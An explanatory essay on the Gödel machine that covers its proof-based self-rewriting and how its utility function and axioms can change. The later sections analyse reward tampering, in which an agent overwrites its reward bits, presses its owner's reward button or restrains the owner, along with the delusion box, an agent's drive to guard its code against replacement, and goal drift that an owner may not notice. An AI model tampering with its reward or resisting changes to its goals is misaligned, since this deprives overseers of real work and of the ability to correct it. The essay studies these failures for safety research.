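# How a Gödel machine can rewrite its own utility function and axioms

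## What a Gödel machine is and how it decides to rewrite itself

A Gödel machine is a design for a computer program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it finds a formal proof that the rewrite is useful. Jürgen Schmidhuber set out the design in *Gödel Machines*, a technical report from the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, in September 2003. A fifth version of the report followed in December 2006. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to their own provability. Schmidhuber's program likewise contains statements about itself, which it uses to work out what would happen if it changed.

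Schmidhuber wanted a general problem solver with no fixed part. Marcus Hutter had already described two very general solvers, HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l), which search through proofs to find good programs. But their proof searchers are hardwired, so any slowness in them is permanent, and Schmidhuber puts the typical slowdown at a constant factor far above 10^1000. In a Gödel machine, the proof searcher is ordinary code, and the machine can speed it up if it can prove that the speed-up is useful. The machine still can't compute anything that other computers can't. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber explains that any traditional computer becomes a Gödel machine once it is loaded with the right software.

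No one has yet built a Gödel machine. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, Bas Steunebrink described his attempt to build one as ongoing (*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*). *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) still calls the machine a theoretical construct. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, the self-improving systems that people have built replace the proof requirement with statistical estimates or benchmark scores.

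### The logic the machine uses

An axiom is a statement used without proof in a formal system. An inference rule is a mechanical procedure for deriving a new statement from earlier ones. For example, modus ponens derives "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Every statement on the list is a theorem. Since each step is mechanical, a simple program can check a proof. The machine's axioms and rules make up its axiom system, A.

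A is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, so a machine with inconsistent axioms could prove any rewrite useful, including a ruinous one. A is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger property than consistency. For example, A might contain an axiom that the shops close at nine when they close at half past eight. A can still be consistent, because nothing in it need contradict that axiom, but it will prove false theorems about when to leave the house.

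The utility function, u, is a formula that assigns a number to the machine's state and environment, with higher numbers for better situations.

### The parts and the axioms

The machine runs in time steps from 1 to T, and T may or may not be known in advance. At each step, the hardware carries out one elementary operation. The machine's state, s, is a string of bits containing everything in memory, including programs, and Env is the state of the outside world. Within s, x holds inputs, y holds outputs, the variable time holds the clock, and p holds the software.

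The initial software, p(1), includes a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver turns inputs into outputs and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher uses three further variables: `proof` holds the proof under construction, `switchprog` holds a candidate program that would rewrite p if it ran, and `switchbit` is a single bit that starts at 0. The searcher's only decision is whether to set `switchbit` to 1.

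The axioms also sit inside p(1), and Schmidhuber sorts them into six kinds:

- Hardware axioms describe how memory changes from one step to the next. One might specify that the register holding the address of the next instruction goes up by 1 at each step, unless it overflows or a jump is due.
- Reward axioms fix what each computation and each output costs, and which inputs count as reward or punishment. One of Schmidhuber's examples adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain pair of input bits reads "11".
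- Environment axioms restrict how the world may respond to outputs. They can be very loose (the world follows some unknown but computable probability distribution) or so strict that they predict everything.
- Uncertainty axioms are the usual axioms of arithmetic, calculus, probability and statistics, plus some for handling strings of symbols.
- Initial state axioms give the contents of memory at step 1, or parts of them, for instance that bits 7 to 9 were "010".
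- Utility axioms define u.

The uncertainty axioms are Schmidhuber's reply to the objection that formal proof doesn't belong in a world where so little is certain. A theorem can be about a probability or an expected value. Machine learning researchers often prove such theorems, and a program with the same axioms could too.

### How the code can describe itself

The initial state axioms look circular because they are part of p(1), which they are supposed to describe. It seems they must contain a description of themselves, which must contain another, and so on without end.

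They need not. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* gives this two-line Python program, which prints exactly its own text:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap in it. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. One stored copy is enough because the template serves both as a pattern to follow and as text to copy. A page from Stanford University retells an analogy from *Scientific American* in which an architect has to draw a blueprint of a studio that contains the blueprint. The architect adds a photocopier to the drawing, and once the studio is built, the builders copy the blueprint and leave the copy there.

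Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that any program can obtain its own code and compute with it, even in a language with no built-in command for doing so, as a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare explains. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls the theorem a standard tool for building programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. Schmidhuber discusses this in only a couple of sentences. He does not require the initial state axioms to be complete, because many theorems about the machine's behaviour don't depend on its exact starting state and because the machine can also read its own memory as it runs. Even with access to its own code, the machine needs proofs to know what that code will do.

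### What the utility function adds up

Schmidhuber allows any utility function that someone can write down formally. His standard example is a "value to go", which counts only what is still to come. In the form that Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, gives it, it is

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here r(τ) is the reward at step τ, and the sum runs from the present step to the machine's last step. E_μ is the expected value under μ, one of the probability distributions that the environment axioms allow. The utility of a situation is therefore the expected total reward from now until the machine stops, given the present state of its memory and of the world.

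The sum excludes past reward. An action that prolongs the machine's life adds terms to the sum, so survival raises utility whenever the extra steps bring reward. Computing time also matters, since searching for proofs uses up steps of the machine's life. (In the December 2003 version of the report, the sum stops at the expected lifetime instead of at T, for the same purpose.) Schmidhuber mentions other possible choices for u, such as worst-case reward or reward per unit of time.

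### One cycle, from search to rewrite

While the machine runs, p(1) spends a fixed fraction of its time on the problem solver, which acts in the world as well as it can. It spends the rest on the proof searcher, which tries out short programs, called proof techniques, that output proofs.

It cannot try them all at once, and Schmidhuber proposes a schedule that he calls Bias-Optimal Proof Search. Each technique w starts with a probability P(w), higher for shorter programs. In phase i the searcher takes every technique whose probability is at least 2^−i, runs it for at most 2^i × P(w) steps, and then wipes its scratch work. A technique with probability 1/1,024 thus gets a single step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. The attraction is that a short technique can produce a very long proof. A searcher that lists all proofs in order of length needs time exponential in the length of the proof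 it is after. (The schedule is only a starting point. Other searchers would do, and the machine can replace this one.)

A proof technique builds its proof with a few special instructions. The instruction get-axiom(n) appends the n-th axiom to the proof. The instruction apply-rule(k, m, n) applies inference rule k to theorems m and n, both already in the proof, and appends the result. If the rule does not fit, the searcher stops the technique. The instruction delete-theorem frees storage. The more unusual state2theorem(m, n) reads part of the machine's current memory and appends its contents as a theorem with a time stamp, so the machine does not have to derive them from its first state. No other instructions write to the proof, so a technique cannot add an invalid step.

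The technique calls set-switchprog(m, n), which copies a piece of its scratch storage into switchprog as the proposed rewrite. The rewrite might replace one slow subroutine of the proof searcher with a version twice as fast, or it might replace all of p. Before p can change, the technique must derive one particular theorem about what would result from running switchprog.

The instruction check() tests whether the last theorem in the proof has the form of a target theorem, described below. Because checking and switching take time, every target theorem specifies a time t₁ for the switch, and check() also tests whether t₁ has passed. If the theorem has the right form and t₁ is still ahead, check() sets switchbit to 1, waits until the clock has passed t₁, and hands control to switchprog, which can run in no other way. switchprog can overwrite everything except the parts reserved for the hardware,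 such as the clock and the input x. It can therefore rewrite p, including the searcher, the axioms and u, and whatever program remains afterwards is the successor.

### The target theorem

A target theorem has this form:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

The sign ⊕ means "with this one bit set as follows", so both sides describe the same machine and world at the same moment, except that switchbit is on in one and off in the other. The inequality means that, at time t₁, the machine can expect more reward over the rest of its life if it runs switchprog than if it keeps running p unchanged.

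The proof only has to establish which side is larger, without calculating either one, and sometimes that is easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine that the searcher uses constantly, and making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, the change is worth making whatever the exact totals are.

The right-hand side, the value of carrying on with p, includes all the reward from later rewrites, because p contains a proof searcher that would go on proposing rewrites and running those it could prove useful. This keeps the machine from accepting the first improvement it finds and missing a much better rewrite a few steps away.

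Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left, p earns 1 unit of reward per step, and switching takes no time. A candidate rewrite would earn 2 units per step but delete the proof searcher, so switching to it would earn 2,000 in total. If the searcher would need another 100 steps to find a rewrite that earns 3 per step, continuing would earn 100 plus 2,700, or 2,800, and the target theorem for the candidate is false. If finding the better rewrite would take 600 steps, continuing would earn only 1,800, and switching to the candidate would be better.

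If the candidate instead earns 2 per step and keeps the searcher running, with the better rewrite again 100 steps away, switching is worth 200 before that rewrite and 2,700 after it. The total of 2,900 is more than the 2,800 from not switching. The left-hand side also includes the effects of whatever the successor does later, including further rewrites.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber states this as a theorem. For any utility function that can be formalised, if A is consistent, then any rewrite the machine carries out after proving a target theorem is globally optimal in the sense that running the current switchprog now has higher utility than waiting until the searcher finds another one.

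The proof is short. The alternative to switching is to keep searching, which includes every switchprog the searcher might still find. If waiting for one of them were better, the searcher could not have proved that switching now is better, given that A is consistent.

The Global Optimality Theorem follows almost entirely from the definition of the target theorem, which already includes the comparison with every later rewrite. It adds only the step from "switching is provably better in A" to "switching is better". Schmidhuber justifies that step by consistency alone, and whether consistency is enough is open to dispute.

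"Globally optimal" also has a narrower meaning than it suggests. A rewrite is compared only with what this searcher would go on to find with these axioms in the time remaining, so a better rewrite that it would never find doesn't count against the present one.

A relaxed version of the target theorem replaces ">" with "≥". The machine may then rewrite itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse, and the optimality theorem holds with "at least as high" in place of "higher". Schmidhuber illustrates this version with an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. The agent has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that a small change to its plans, setting off now, is worth making, and it can leave the details for later.

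The machine may never rewrite itself. If pressing a lever brings reward forever, a short proof may be enough for the machine to drop a long set-up phase and start pressing, but in other cases no proof exists. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable, and "this rewrite is useful" can be one of them. The machine cannot make such a rewrite, even if it would help. Schmidhuber grants that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a target theorem. In those cases, p(1) runs for the machine's whole lifetime with its original problem solver.

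## Where the utility function is stored and what can write to it

A Gödel machine stores the formula for its utility function u in its utility axioms, but four other parts of its memory also help determine what it pursues: the input bits that carry the reward signal, the reward axioms that convert those bits into amounts, the symbol "u" in the target theorem, and the code of check(), which recognises that theorem. Altering any of these five parts can change the machine's behaviour, and some are much easier to alter than others.

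### A map of the memory

In a paper that presents the Gödel machine as a technical account of consciousness, Schmidhuber maps the machine's memory and marks what can write to each part. Only the hardware writes to the clock, the input x and some variables of its own. The problem solver writes to the output y and to some temporary storage. Proof techniques write to their scratch storage and, through the special instructions, to `proof`, `switchprog` and `switchbit`. A single block of axioms in p(1) covers the hardware, the software, the environment, the costs and the goals. Only a switchprog can rewrite any of p(1), so the goals have the same protection as the description of the instruction register.

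| What helps to fix the goal | Where it sits | Can switchprog overwrite it? | What an overwrite would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal (for example, two input bits) | The input x | No | It would credit reward that the world never sent, with u unchanged |
| Reward axioms | Axiom block in p | Yes | The successor would count other inputs as reward, or count the same inputs for more or less |
| Utility axioms | Axiom block in p | Yes | The successor would add up something else, such as worst-case reward |
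| The symbol u in the target theorem | The pattern that check() looks for, in p | Yes | The successor would need proofs about a different quantity |
| The code of check() | With the other special instructions, in p | Yes | The successor could rewrite itself on the strength of a weaker theorem, or of none |

check() compares strings of symbols with a pattern that is fixed except for the time t₁, and it never calculates a utility. The symbol u in that pattern gets its meaning only from the utility axioms.

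Suppose a switchprog replaces the utility axioms with new ones that count every reward as a cost, and leaves check() as it was. The successor's check() still looks for the same string, but a proof of that string now shows that a rewrite will *lower* the reward the old axioms counted. Suppose instead that a switchprog changes the letter in the pattern from u to v, and no axiom mentions v. A consistent successor can then never prove a target theorem, so it keeps its software for the rest of its life. (Either rewrite would first need a proof that it raises u as the old axioms define it.)

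The table leaves out the problem solver, which matters more early in the machine's life than anything the table lists. Any learning algorithm the designers choose for the problem solver has its own aim built into its code. The utility axioms have no influence on what the machine does in the world until the proof searcher proves its first target theorem. If the designers load a problem solver that maximises parcels per hour and utility axioms that count only undamaged parcels, the machine will try to maximise parcels per hour until a proof causes it to change.

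### What the 2003 and 2006 versions allow

In the abstract of the December 2003 version, Schmidhuber describes a machine that rewrites any part of its software, "including axioms and proof searcher". He lists the utility function alongside the axioms in the closing summary, though not in the abstract. He also claims that the machine has no unmodifiable software.

The 2006 version's exception for the clock, the inputs and other hardware-reserved parts was already in the December 2003 version's definition of check(). The exception is compatible with the claim about software, since the clock and the inputs are data. However, Schmidhuber also allows the hardware to be simulated on an ordinary computer by a program he calls unchangeable. In that case, switchprog can't modify the simulating program, and the claim holds only for the software running on top of it.

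Schmidhuber sets up p(1) to modify only certain limited parts of the state until it can prove that modifying other parts would be useful. Only software enforces this restriction, since programs in the machine's memory can in principle write to every named variable except the clock and x. If a bug caused a write to the axiom block, nothing in the described hardware would prevent it. Schmidhuber adds another software lock for searchers that survive a rewrite. They freeze the proof technique that found the target theorem, so that later techniques can read and copy it but not alter it, although a later switchprog could remove this lock too.

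Anyone who can send the machine suitably marked inputs can also cause changes to p, including changes to the utility axioms, if the original axioms let the machine accept those inputs as theorems from a teacher, without further proof. Schmidhuber mentions this option, expects it to speed up the proof search greatly, and warns that it may be dangerous. Switchprog can't write to x, but whoever sends the inputs can, and a marked input could contain a complete target theorem. A proof technique would then only have to put a program in switchprog and copy the theorem into `proof`, and check() would start the rewrite.

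### The reward register

The clearest case of why write access matters is Schmidhuber's reward axiom about a pair of input bits. The December 2003 version doesn't contain it. That version only defines total reward as the sum of the rewards at each step, and leaves open where those come from. The later example ties reward to bits 17 and 18 of the state:

$$s_{17:18}(t_2) = \text{'11'} \;\rightarrow\; R(t_1, t_2) = R(t_1, t_2 - 1) + 3$$

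Here R(t₁, t₂) is the total reward between steps t₁ and t₂, so the axiom adds reward at every step for which the bits are "11", not only when a new input arrives. When introducing the axiom, Schmidhuber assumes that only external inputs can change these bits.

Without that assumption, a switchprog can overwrite the two reward bits. Suppose the machine has 1,000 cycles left and its ordinary work makes "11" arrive in one cycle out of ten, which is worth 300 units over the rest of its life. A candidate switchprog writes "11" into the bits once. They then read "11" in every remaining cycle, which is worth 3,000 units, less a few for the time the write takes. The target theorem for this switchprog is true, and it may be unusually easy to prove, because most of the proof concerns the machine's own memory, which the hardware axioms describe exactly. The rewrite leaves the reward axioms, the utility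 axioms and check() unchanged, and by the Global Optimality Theorem it counts as a globally optimal self-change.

Much therefore depends on the assumption that the bits storing the utility function are unwritable. This must also be true of the physical memory, because an axiom that describes the bits as unwritable does not prevent a write.

Even then, the assumption leaves a gap, because x changes only after some program on the machine has requested a new input. Suppose a genuine "11" arrives with 1,000 cycles left, and the machine never requests an input again. The bits stay at "11", the axiom adds 3 at every step, and the total is again 3,000. This satisfies the assumption, since an external input did set the bits. The machine gets no new information about the world from then on, but u contains no term for that. A designer could close the gap by counting reward only at the first step after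 each request.

Even a perfect lock on the utility axioms would not stop the machine from manipulating its reward input. Suppose the machine controls a courier robot, and the owner presses a button that sends "11" after each delivery. The robot could press the button itself, or restrain the owner until the owner presses it. The reward axiom refers to the two bits, not to parcels, so the present u counts these rewards in full. Neither plan changes u, so the lock would have nothing to detect. The proof requirement doesn't help either, because it applies only to changes in p. The problem solver's outputs need no proof, and an ordinary learning algorithm could discover the button by trial and error.

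Schmidhuber accepts this general kind of behaviour where the task calls for it. In what he calls uninteresting environments, where repeating one action forever brings the most reward, the machine may even delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Others saw a problem with this kind of behaviour early on. Bill Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* notes that Hutter discussed agents that maximise reward by corrupting its source in the environment. According to a LessWrong wiki entry edited by Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Hutter's idealised agent AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

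### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau formalized this worry in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their agents, like AIXI, consider every computable environment that fits their experience and choose the action with the highest expected utility. A delusion box between the agent and the world can alter observations before they reach the agent. Each action has one part that acts on the world and another that gives the box a program to run on the next observation. At first, the box passes observations through unchanged.

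In this first model, the agent can't modify its own code, so its utility function is safe from change. The model only tests what an agent does when it controls its inputs.

For an agent whose utility is the reward in its latest observation, on a scale from 0 to 1, the argument takes a few lines. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to the existence of the box, and r̄ the reward that it expects per step if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box gives a reward of 1 if the box exists, so this option is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that honest work earns the full 1 in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

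$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

An agent that expects 0.5 per step from honest work will switch to the box by the time P, its probability that the box works, reaches two-thirds. If it expects 0.9 from honest work, it may hold out until P reaches 0.91. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P to be high enough for the argument to hold.

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward signal doesn't prevent this if the agent judges whether it has reached the goal from its observations alone, because the box can supply those observations. In Ring and Orseau's version, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. Suppose the real task takes ten steps and three faked observations would satisfy the test. Faking is then worth at least P/8 and the real task at most 1/1,024, so the agent will use the box if P exceeds 1/128. An agent whose utility comes from predicting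 its observations correctly also uses the box, to feed itself a sequence it can predict.

The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge. Its utility rises as its experience rules out more of the environments it considered possible. It too calculates utility from its history of actions and observations, but it learns nothing about the world from data it wrote itself, so the best such agent won't use the box consistently. Whether an agent does so therefore depends on whether it can manufacture inputs that score well. Seeking knowledge is a very specific goal, though, and wouldn't lead an agent to do practical work such as delivering parcels.

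Ring and Orseau mention the Gödel machine only in a footnote, where they remark that it would not prevent the agent from using the delusion box. They don't argue the point, but the reward-register example supports it. With Schmidhuber's standard u, a box that fills x with "11" raises the expected total of future reward. If a rewrite would help the machine build or use such a box, the target theorem for that rewrite can be true, and the proof requirement would not rule it out. Ring and Orseau's conclusions don't automatically apply to a Gödel machine, because they offer "arguments" and not proofs, their agents need unlimited computation, and a Gödel machine might never find the relevant theorem. Limited resources make it less certain that the machine would use a box, but they don't lower the value u assigns to using one.

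In a second model, the environment can also read and overwrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue, for a simplified case, that the best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive with its code intact. The box supplies as much reward as the agent can use, so the agent only needs to prevent anything from replacing the program that operates the box. Such an agent carefully guards its utility function but does none of the work that the reward was meant to encourage.

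### Utility over the world instead of the inputs

All of this depends on u being a function of the inputs. Schmidhuber's formalism doesn't require that. His u has two arguments, the machine's state s and the environment Env, and it is only the standard example that adds up rewards encoded in s. A designer could instead write

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\,\text{number of parcels at the right doors at step } T \;\Big|\; s, Env\right]$$

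Under this u, neither pressing the button nor freezing the register at "11" adds utility. A box that faked the inputs would take time to build and deliver no parcels. If the axioms describe parcels correctly, the target theorem is false for a rewrite whose only effect is to build the box, so the delusion-box argument, as Ring and Orseau state it, doesn't apply.

The machine still has to find out where the parcels are, and x is its only source. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and places the delusion box in the second group. In one of its hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The designers presumably cared about the car's actual position, but the program measured position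 by the GPS reading. A Gödel machine would have the same fault if its environment axioms equated a "11" in the register with a delivered parcel. Any action that provably produced "11" would then provably deliver a parcel, and the new u would be no better than the old one. To be useful, the axioms have to treat the sensor as a separate thing that can fail and that the machine can interfere with.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a way to do this for agents that have to learn how their world works. The agent first infers the most probable model of its environment, q, from everything that it has done and observed. It then calculates utility from the state of the world according to the model:

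$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Here h is the history of actions and observations, z is one possible history of the model's internal states, and u_q is the utility of h and z together. The formula weights each way the world might be by its probability given h.

Because h includes the agent's actions, the agent can discount observations it has faked. Suppose a camera image of a parcel at the door normally makes it 90% probable that the parcel is there, and a delivered parcel is worth 1. The image is then worth 0.9. If h also records that the agent has just programmed a box to display that image, the image is no longer evidence of a parcel. The probability returns to what it was before the image, perhaps 5%, so the fake is worth 0.05. Hibbard compares this with his confidence that his dogs are resting in the kitchen, where he can't see them. He cares about the dogs, and he judges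 how they are from his mental model of the house. A film on television also gives him false observations, but he uses those to update his model of a make-believe world.

How much of this carries over to a Gödel machine depends on its environment axioms. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. If the designers know the environment completely, as in chess, they can define the utility function directly in terms of it. If they know nothing about the environment, they can't define a utility function over its contents. He places the physical world between these two, where the designers can supply specifications, such as descriptions or pictures of a parcel, and the agent looks for a match in its learned model. Schmidhuber's environment axioms cover the same range. With the loosest ones, no axiom mentions parcels, so a parcel-counting u has nothing to refer to, and the machine would more or less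 have to fall back on a u defined over inputs.

Hibbard supports his proposal with two worked examples rather than a proof that covers a broad class of agents, and he says that it won't work in every environment. The specifications may match nothing in the model. The model also has to be accurate, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives this objection little weight because an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious failures. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, is in more danger from the pistol than from self-delusion. That argument seems right for gross errors. It is less reassuring when the model is good except in how it represents the agent's own sensors, because a search for high utility will tend to find that weak point.

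A learned model would also add an entry to the memory map. "Parcel" would mean whatever structure in the model best matched the specification. Hibbard expects agents in real settings to keep learning after they start using the model. If a Gödel machine kept such a model in the problem solver's working storage, ordinary learning could change what u counts without a switchprog, a target theorem or any change to the utility axioms.

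## How the old utility function judges a new one

Before a Gödel machine can rewrite its utility axioms through a switchprog, it must prove a target theorem, and the u in that theorem is its current utility function. Schmidhuber states this rule twice in the 2006 version of his report. In a list of possible self-improvements, he lets the machine change its utility function and target theorem only if the new ones are provably better according to the old ones. Later, he considers a switchprog that installs a "bogus" utility function that makes unfounded promises of big rewards in the near future. He says the machine can't run this switchprog because it would first have to prove that the rewrite is useful according to its present utility function.

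### Deriving the rule from the target theorem

Neither statement adds a safeguard to the design, because both follow from the target theorem. Let p′ be the successor and u′ the utility function that switchprog would give it. Let V_u(q) be the total reward, as u counts it, that the machine can expect from time t₁ to the end of its life if program q has control at t₁. This total includes the reward that comes after q's own later rewrites. The target theorem then amounts to

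$$V_u(p') > V_u(p)$$

Both sides of the target inequality use the same u, because check() accepts no other pattern. The new function u′ appears in the proof only as part of the text of p′. It matters only if it changes what the successor does, and the old axioms determine the reward for that behavior. A bogus u′ can assign arbitrarily high values, but these would help only in a comparison such as V_{u′}(p′) > V_u(p), which isn't a target theorem, so check() would ignore a proof of it.

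### An example with 100 steps left

Suppose the machine controls a courier robot, u counts parcels delivered undamaged, and 100 steps remain at t₁. The present program, p, earns 1 unit per step. If the machine doesn't switch now, its searcher moves on to other proof techniques, and A proves that it will find no useful rewrite for the next 70 steps. In Schmidhuber's search schedule, this could be the time until the next phase, which runs all the techniques again. A also proves that any later rewrite will take at least 5 steps to install, during which the machine earns nothing, and will then earn at most 2 units per step. Continuing with p is therefore worth at most 70 + 25 × 2 = 120 units.

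| What switchprog installs | What the successor earns by the old u | Total | Target theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bogus utility function | Nothing | 0 | False |
| A cheaper proxy | Nothing for 5 steps, then 2 per step for 95 steps | 190 | True |
| The same proxy with an extra clause | The same | 190 | True |

The bogus utility function gives the successor 1,000 units per step whatever it does. The successor would score 95,000 units under this function, but because every action scores the same, it idles and delivers no parcels.

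The proxy rewards the successor for spending as little time as possible at each door. Proofs about time at doors are much shorter than proofs about parcels, so the successor plans faster, and A proves that the successor will deliver twice as many parcels as p would have. The old u does not measure time at doors, but switching to the proxy scores higher under it because more parcels arrive.

The extra clause gives the successor 50 units for each parcel it destroys if the input ever reads "0110". One of the environment axioms rules this input out, so A proves that the clause will never affect what the successor does. The total is again 190, and the rewrite passes. The text of the utility function can therefore change in any way that makes no provable difference to the old reward, though a clause like this would take effect if the axiom about "0110" were false. Both versions of the proxy score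 above 120, and the machine does not compare them with each other. It installs whichever one its searcher proves useful first.

Since Schmidhuber's rule also covers the target theorem, the machine can lower its own standard of proof if doing so raises u. Suppose a switchprog changes check() so that the successor also accepts rewrites that have only done well in a trial run. The change takes 5 steps to install. A proves that the successor will earn 1 unit per step for 10 steps, then accept such a rewrite and spend another 5 steps installing it. For the remaining 80 steps, the new program has a 90% chance of earning 2 units per step and a 10% chance of earning nothing. The expected total is 10 + 80 × 1.8 = 154, so the change passes, despite a 10% chance of earning only 10 units in the rest of the machine's life. If the designers had defined u as worst-case reward instead of expected reward,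 the left-hand side would be 10 and the change would fail, since p is sure to earn more than that.

### Omohundro's argument for preserving goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argues that designers may not need to build such a rule in, because almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it.

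In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference talk, Omohundro (2009) argues that a system with a goal takes the actions most likely to achieve it, and that one possible action is to change its own software. A better algorithm improves everything the system does from then on, but a slight change to its goal could make it act badly, as judged by its present goal, for the rest of its existence. The system can also foresee that its later versions will modify themselves, so it has reason to write its present goals down clearly and protect them. Omohundro imagines a malicious arsonist giving a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, which would lead it to destroy what it used to value. To score well by its own utility function, a system should, in his words, "maximize your utility, not some other utility".

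In the target theorem's terms, Omohundro claims that V_u(p′) is smaller than V_u(p) for most changes of goal, because a successor that pursues something else usually does less for u. The target theorem for such a change is then false, so a Gödel machine with sound axioms will not make the change. But Omohundro says "almost all" and describes some exceptions, for which the target theorem can be true.

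### Changes that can pass

The least worrying case is a new formula that always gives the same value as the old one but is easier to work with. The old axioms might define utility as the sum, over all time steps, of three times the probability that the reward bits are "11". The new ones might define it as three times the expected number of steps with those bits. Proof techniques have to reason about u, so a simpler formula shortens their proofs. Suppose the new formula takes 5 steps to install and halves the wait for the next useful rewrite from 70 steps to 35. The machine earns 35 units during that wait, spends 5 more steps installing the rewrite, and then earns 2 units per step for the remaining 55 steps. The total is 145, compared with 120 under the old formula. Schmidhuber describes the same kind of change for axioms in general, where the machine may replace or supplement axioms with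 theorems that follow from them.

Omohundro mentions that a system whose utility function takes up a lot of storage may delete the portions it doesn't expect to use, though he considers this unlikely in practice. For a Gödel machine, this deletion would be the reverse of adding the "0110" clause, and it would depend on the same sort of axiom about which inputs never arrive.

Other people or machines can also make a change of utility function worthwhile by how they react to it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products. Suppose the courier would still deliver some parcels after such a change and earn half a unit per step by the old utility function, or 47.5 units over 95 steps. A payment worth more than 72.5 units would then bring the total above 120. If continuing unchanged were instead worth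 at most 60 units, a payment of 13 would be enough. According to the same paper, a system defeated in war can be expected to accept a modified utility function that keeps some of its original goals if the alternative is destruction. Destruction makes the right-hand side of the target theorem zero, so almost any u′ that preserves a little of the old work will pass. Anyone who can credibly threaten the machine can therefore influence which utility functions it will accept.

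Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a subtler case, in which a system changes its utility function to make a threat credible. Suppose the courier would lose 80 units if a rival blocked its road. Retaliating would use another 20 units and recover nothing, so a courier that follows the old u won't retaliate. The rival can read the courier's code and knows this, and the probability of a blockade is one-half, for an expected loss of 40 units. If the courier adds a clause that rewards retaliation and shows it to the rival, the probability falls to one in twenty. The expected loss is then 100/20, or 5 units, so the clause is worth 35 units minus whatever it takes to install. If the blockade happens anyway, the successor will use 20 units on retaliation that is pure waste under the old u. The threat is credible because the successor won't delete the clause first. To do so, it would need a proof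 that the deletion was useful according to the new utility function, which rewards retaliation.

The machine may even stop storing any utility function, in the uninteresting environments where, as Schmidhuber puts it, reward "is maximized by becoming dumb". Suppose a lever pays 2 units per press, and p presses it only every other step because the proof search takes up the rest. A tiny loop that only presses the lever takes 5 steps to install and then earns 190 units. The machine can then delete the proof searcher and the utility axioms, which only the searcher used. In an overview of the field, Schmidhuber (2006) says that each rewrite can be globally optimal by the utility function even when it destroys the proof searcher. Here the machine serves u best by deleting it, whereas Omohundro expected systems to write their goals down ever more explicitly. The loop would keep pressing even if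 the lever stopped paying, but A contains a proof that the lever won't stop paying.

Omohundro's oddest exception is a utility function about itself, such as the total time for which the utility function stored in the system has the value zero. A Gödel machine could have this u, because u takes the machine's state s as an argument and the utility axioms are part of s. The machine does best by overwriting those axioms with a function that is always zero. Omohundro calls this case obscure and probably not something anyone would want to design. With the strict target theorem, the successor never changes its software again, because it would first have to prove that 0 > 0, which no consistent system can do.

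### What the relaxed target theorem adds

Under the relaxed target theorem, which uses "≥" in place of ">", the self-zeroing machine's successor can trivially prove that 0 ≥ 0 for any switchprog. It may therefore run the first one its searcher tries and overwrite the zero function. To keep the zero function in place, the switchprog that installs it would also have to disable check().

The relaxed version also matters for more ordinary utility functions. With ">", the machine can add the "0110" clause to its utility axioms only together with something that brings a gain, such as the proxy. A switchprog that adds the clause alone changes no reward, so the two sides are equal at best. With "≥", equality is enough, so the machine can add the clause alone if the installation loses no reward, for instance because the courier is waiting at a closed gate. The machine could make any number of such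 changes in a row.

The old utility function offers least protection when the machine has nothing left to gain or lose. Suppose the courier's only reward is 1 unit at step T for finishing today's route, and it has already finished. It will get the unit whatever it does now, so both sides of the relaxed target theorem equal 1, and the machine may adopt any u′ whose installation doesn't interfere with that reward. An owner who hopes to extend the machine's life and send it out again tomorrow may find that it now has a quite different goal. A strict target theorem would have left u in place, because no change could have improved on 1.

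### What binds the successor

Once switchprog has run, the machine no longer uses the old utility function u. Nothing in the design prevents a further change that is acceptable under u′ but would have been ruled out under u. The old utility function can therefore constrain later changes only through the proof of the first rewrite.

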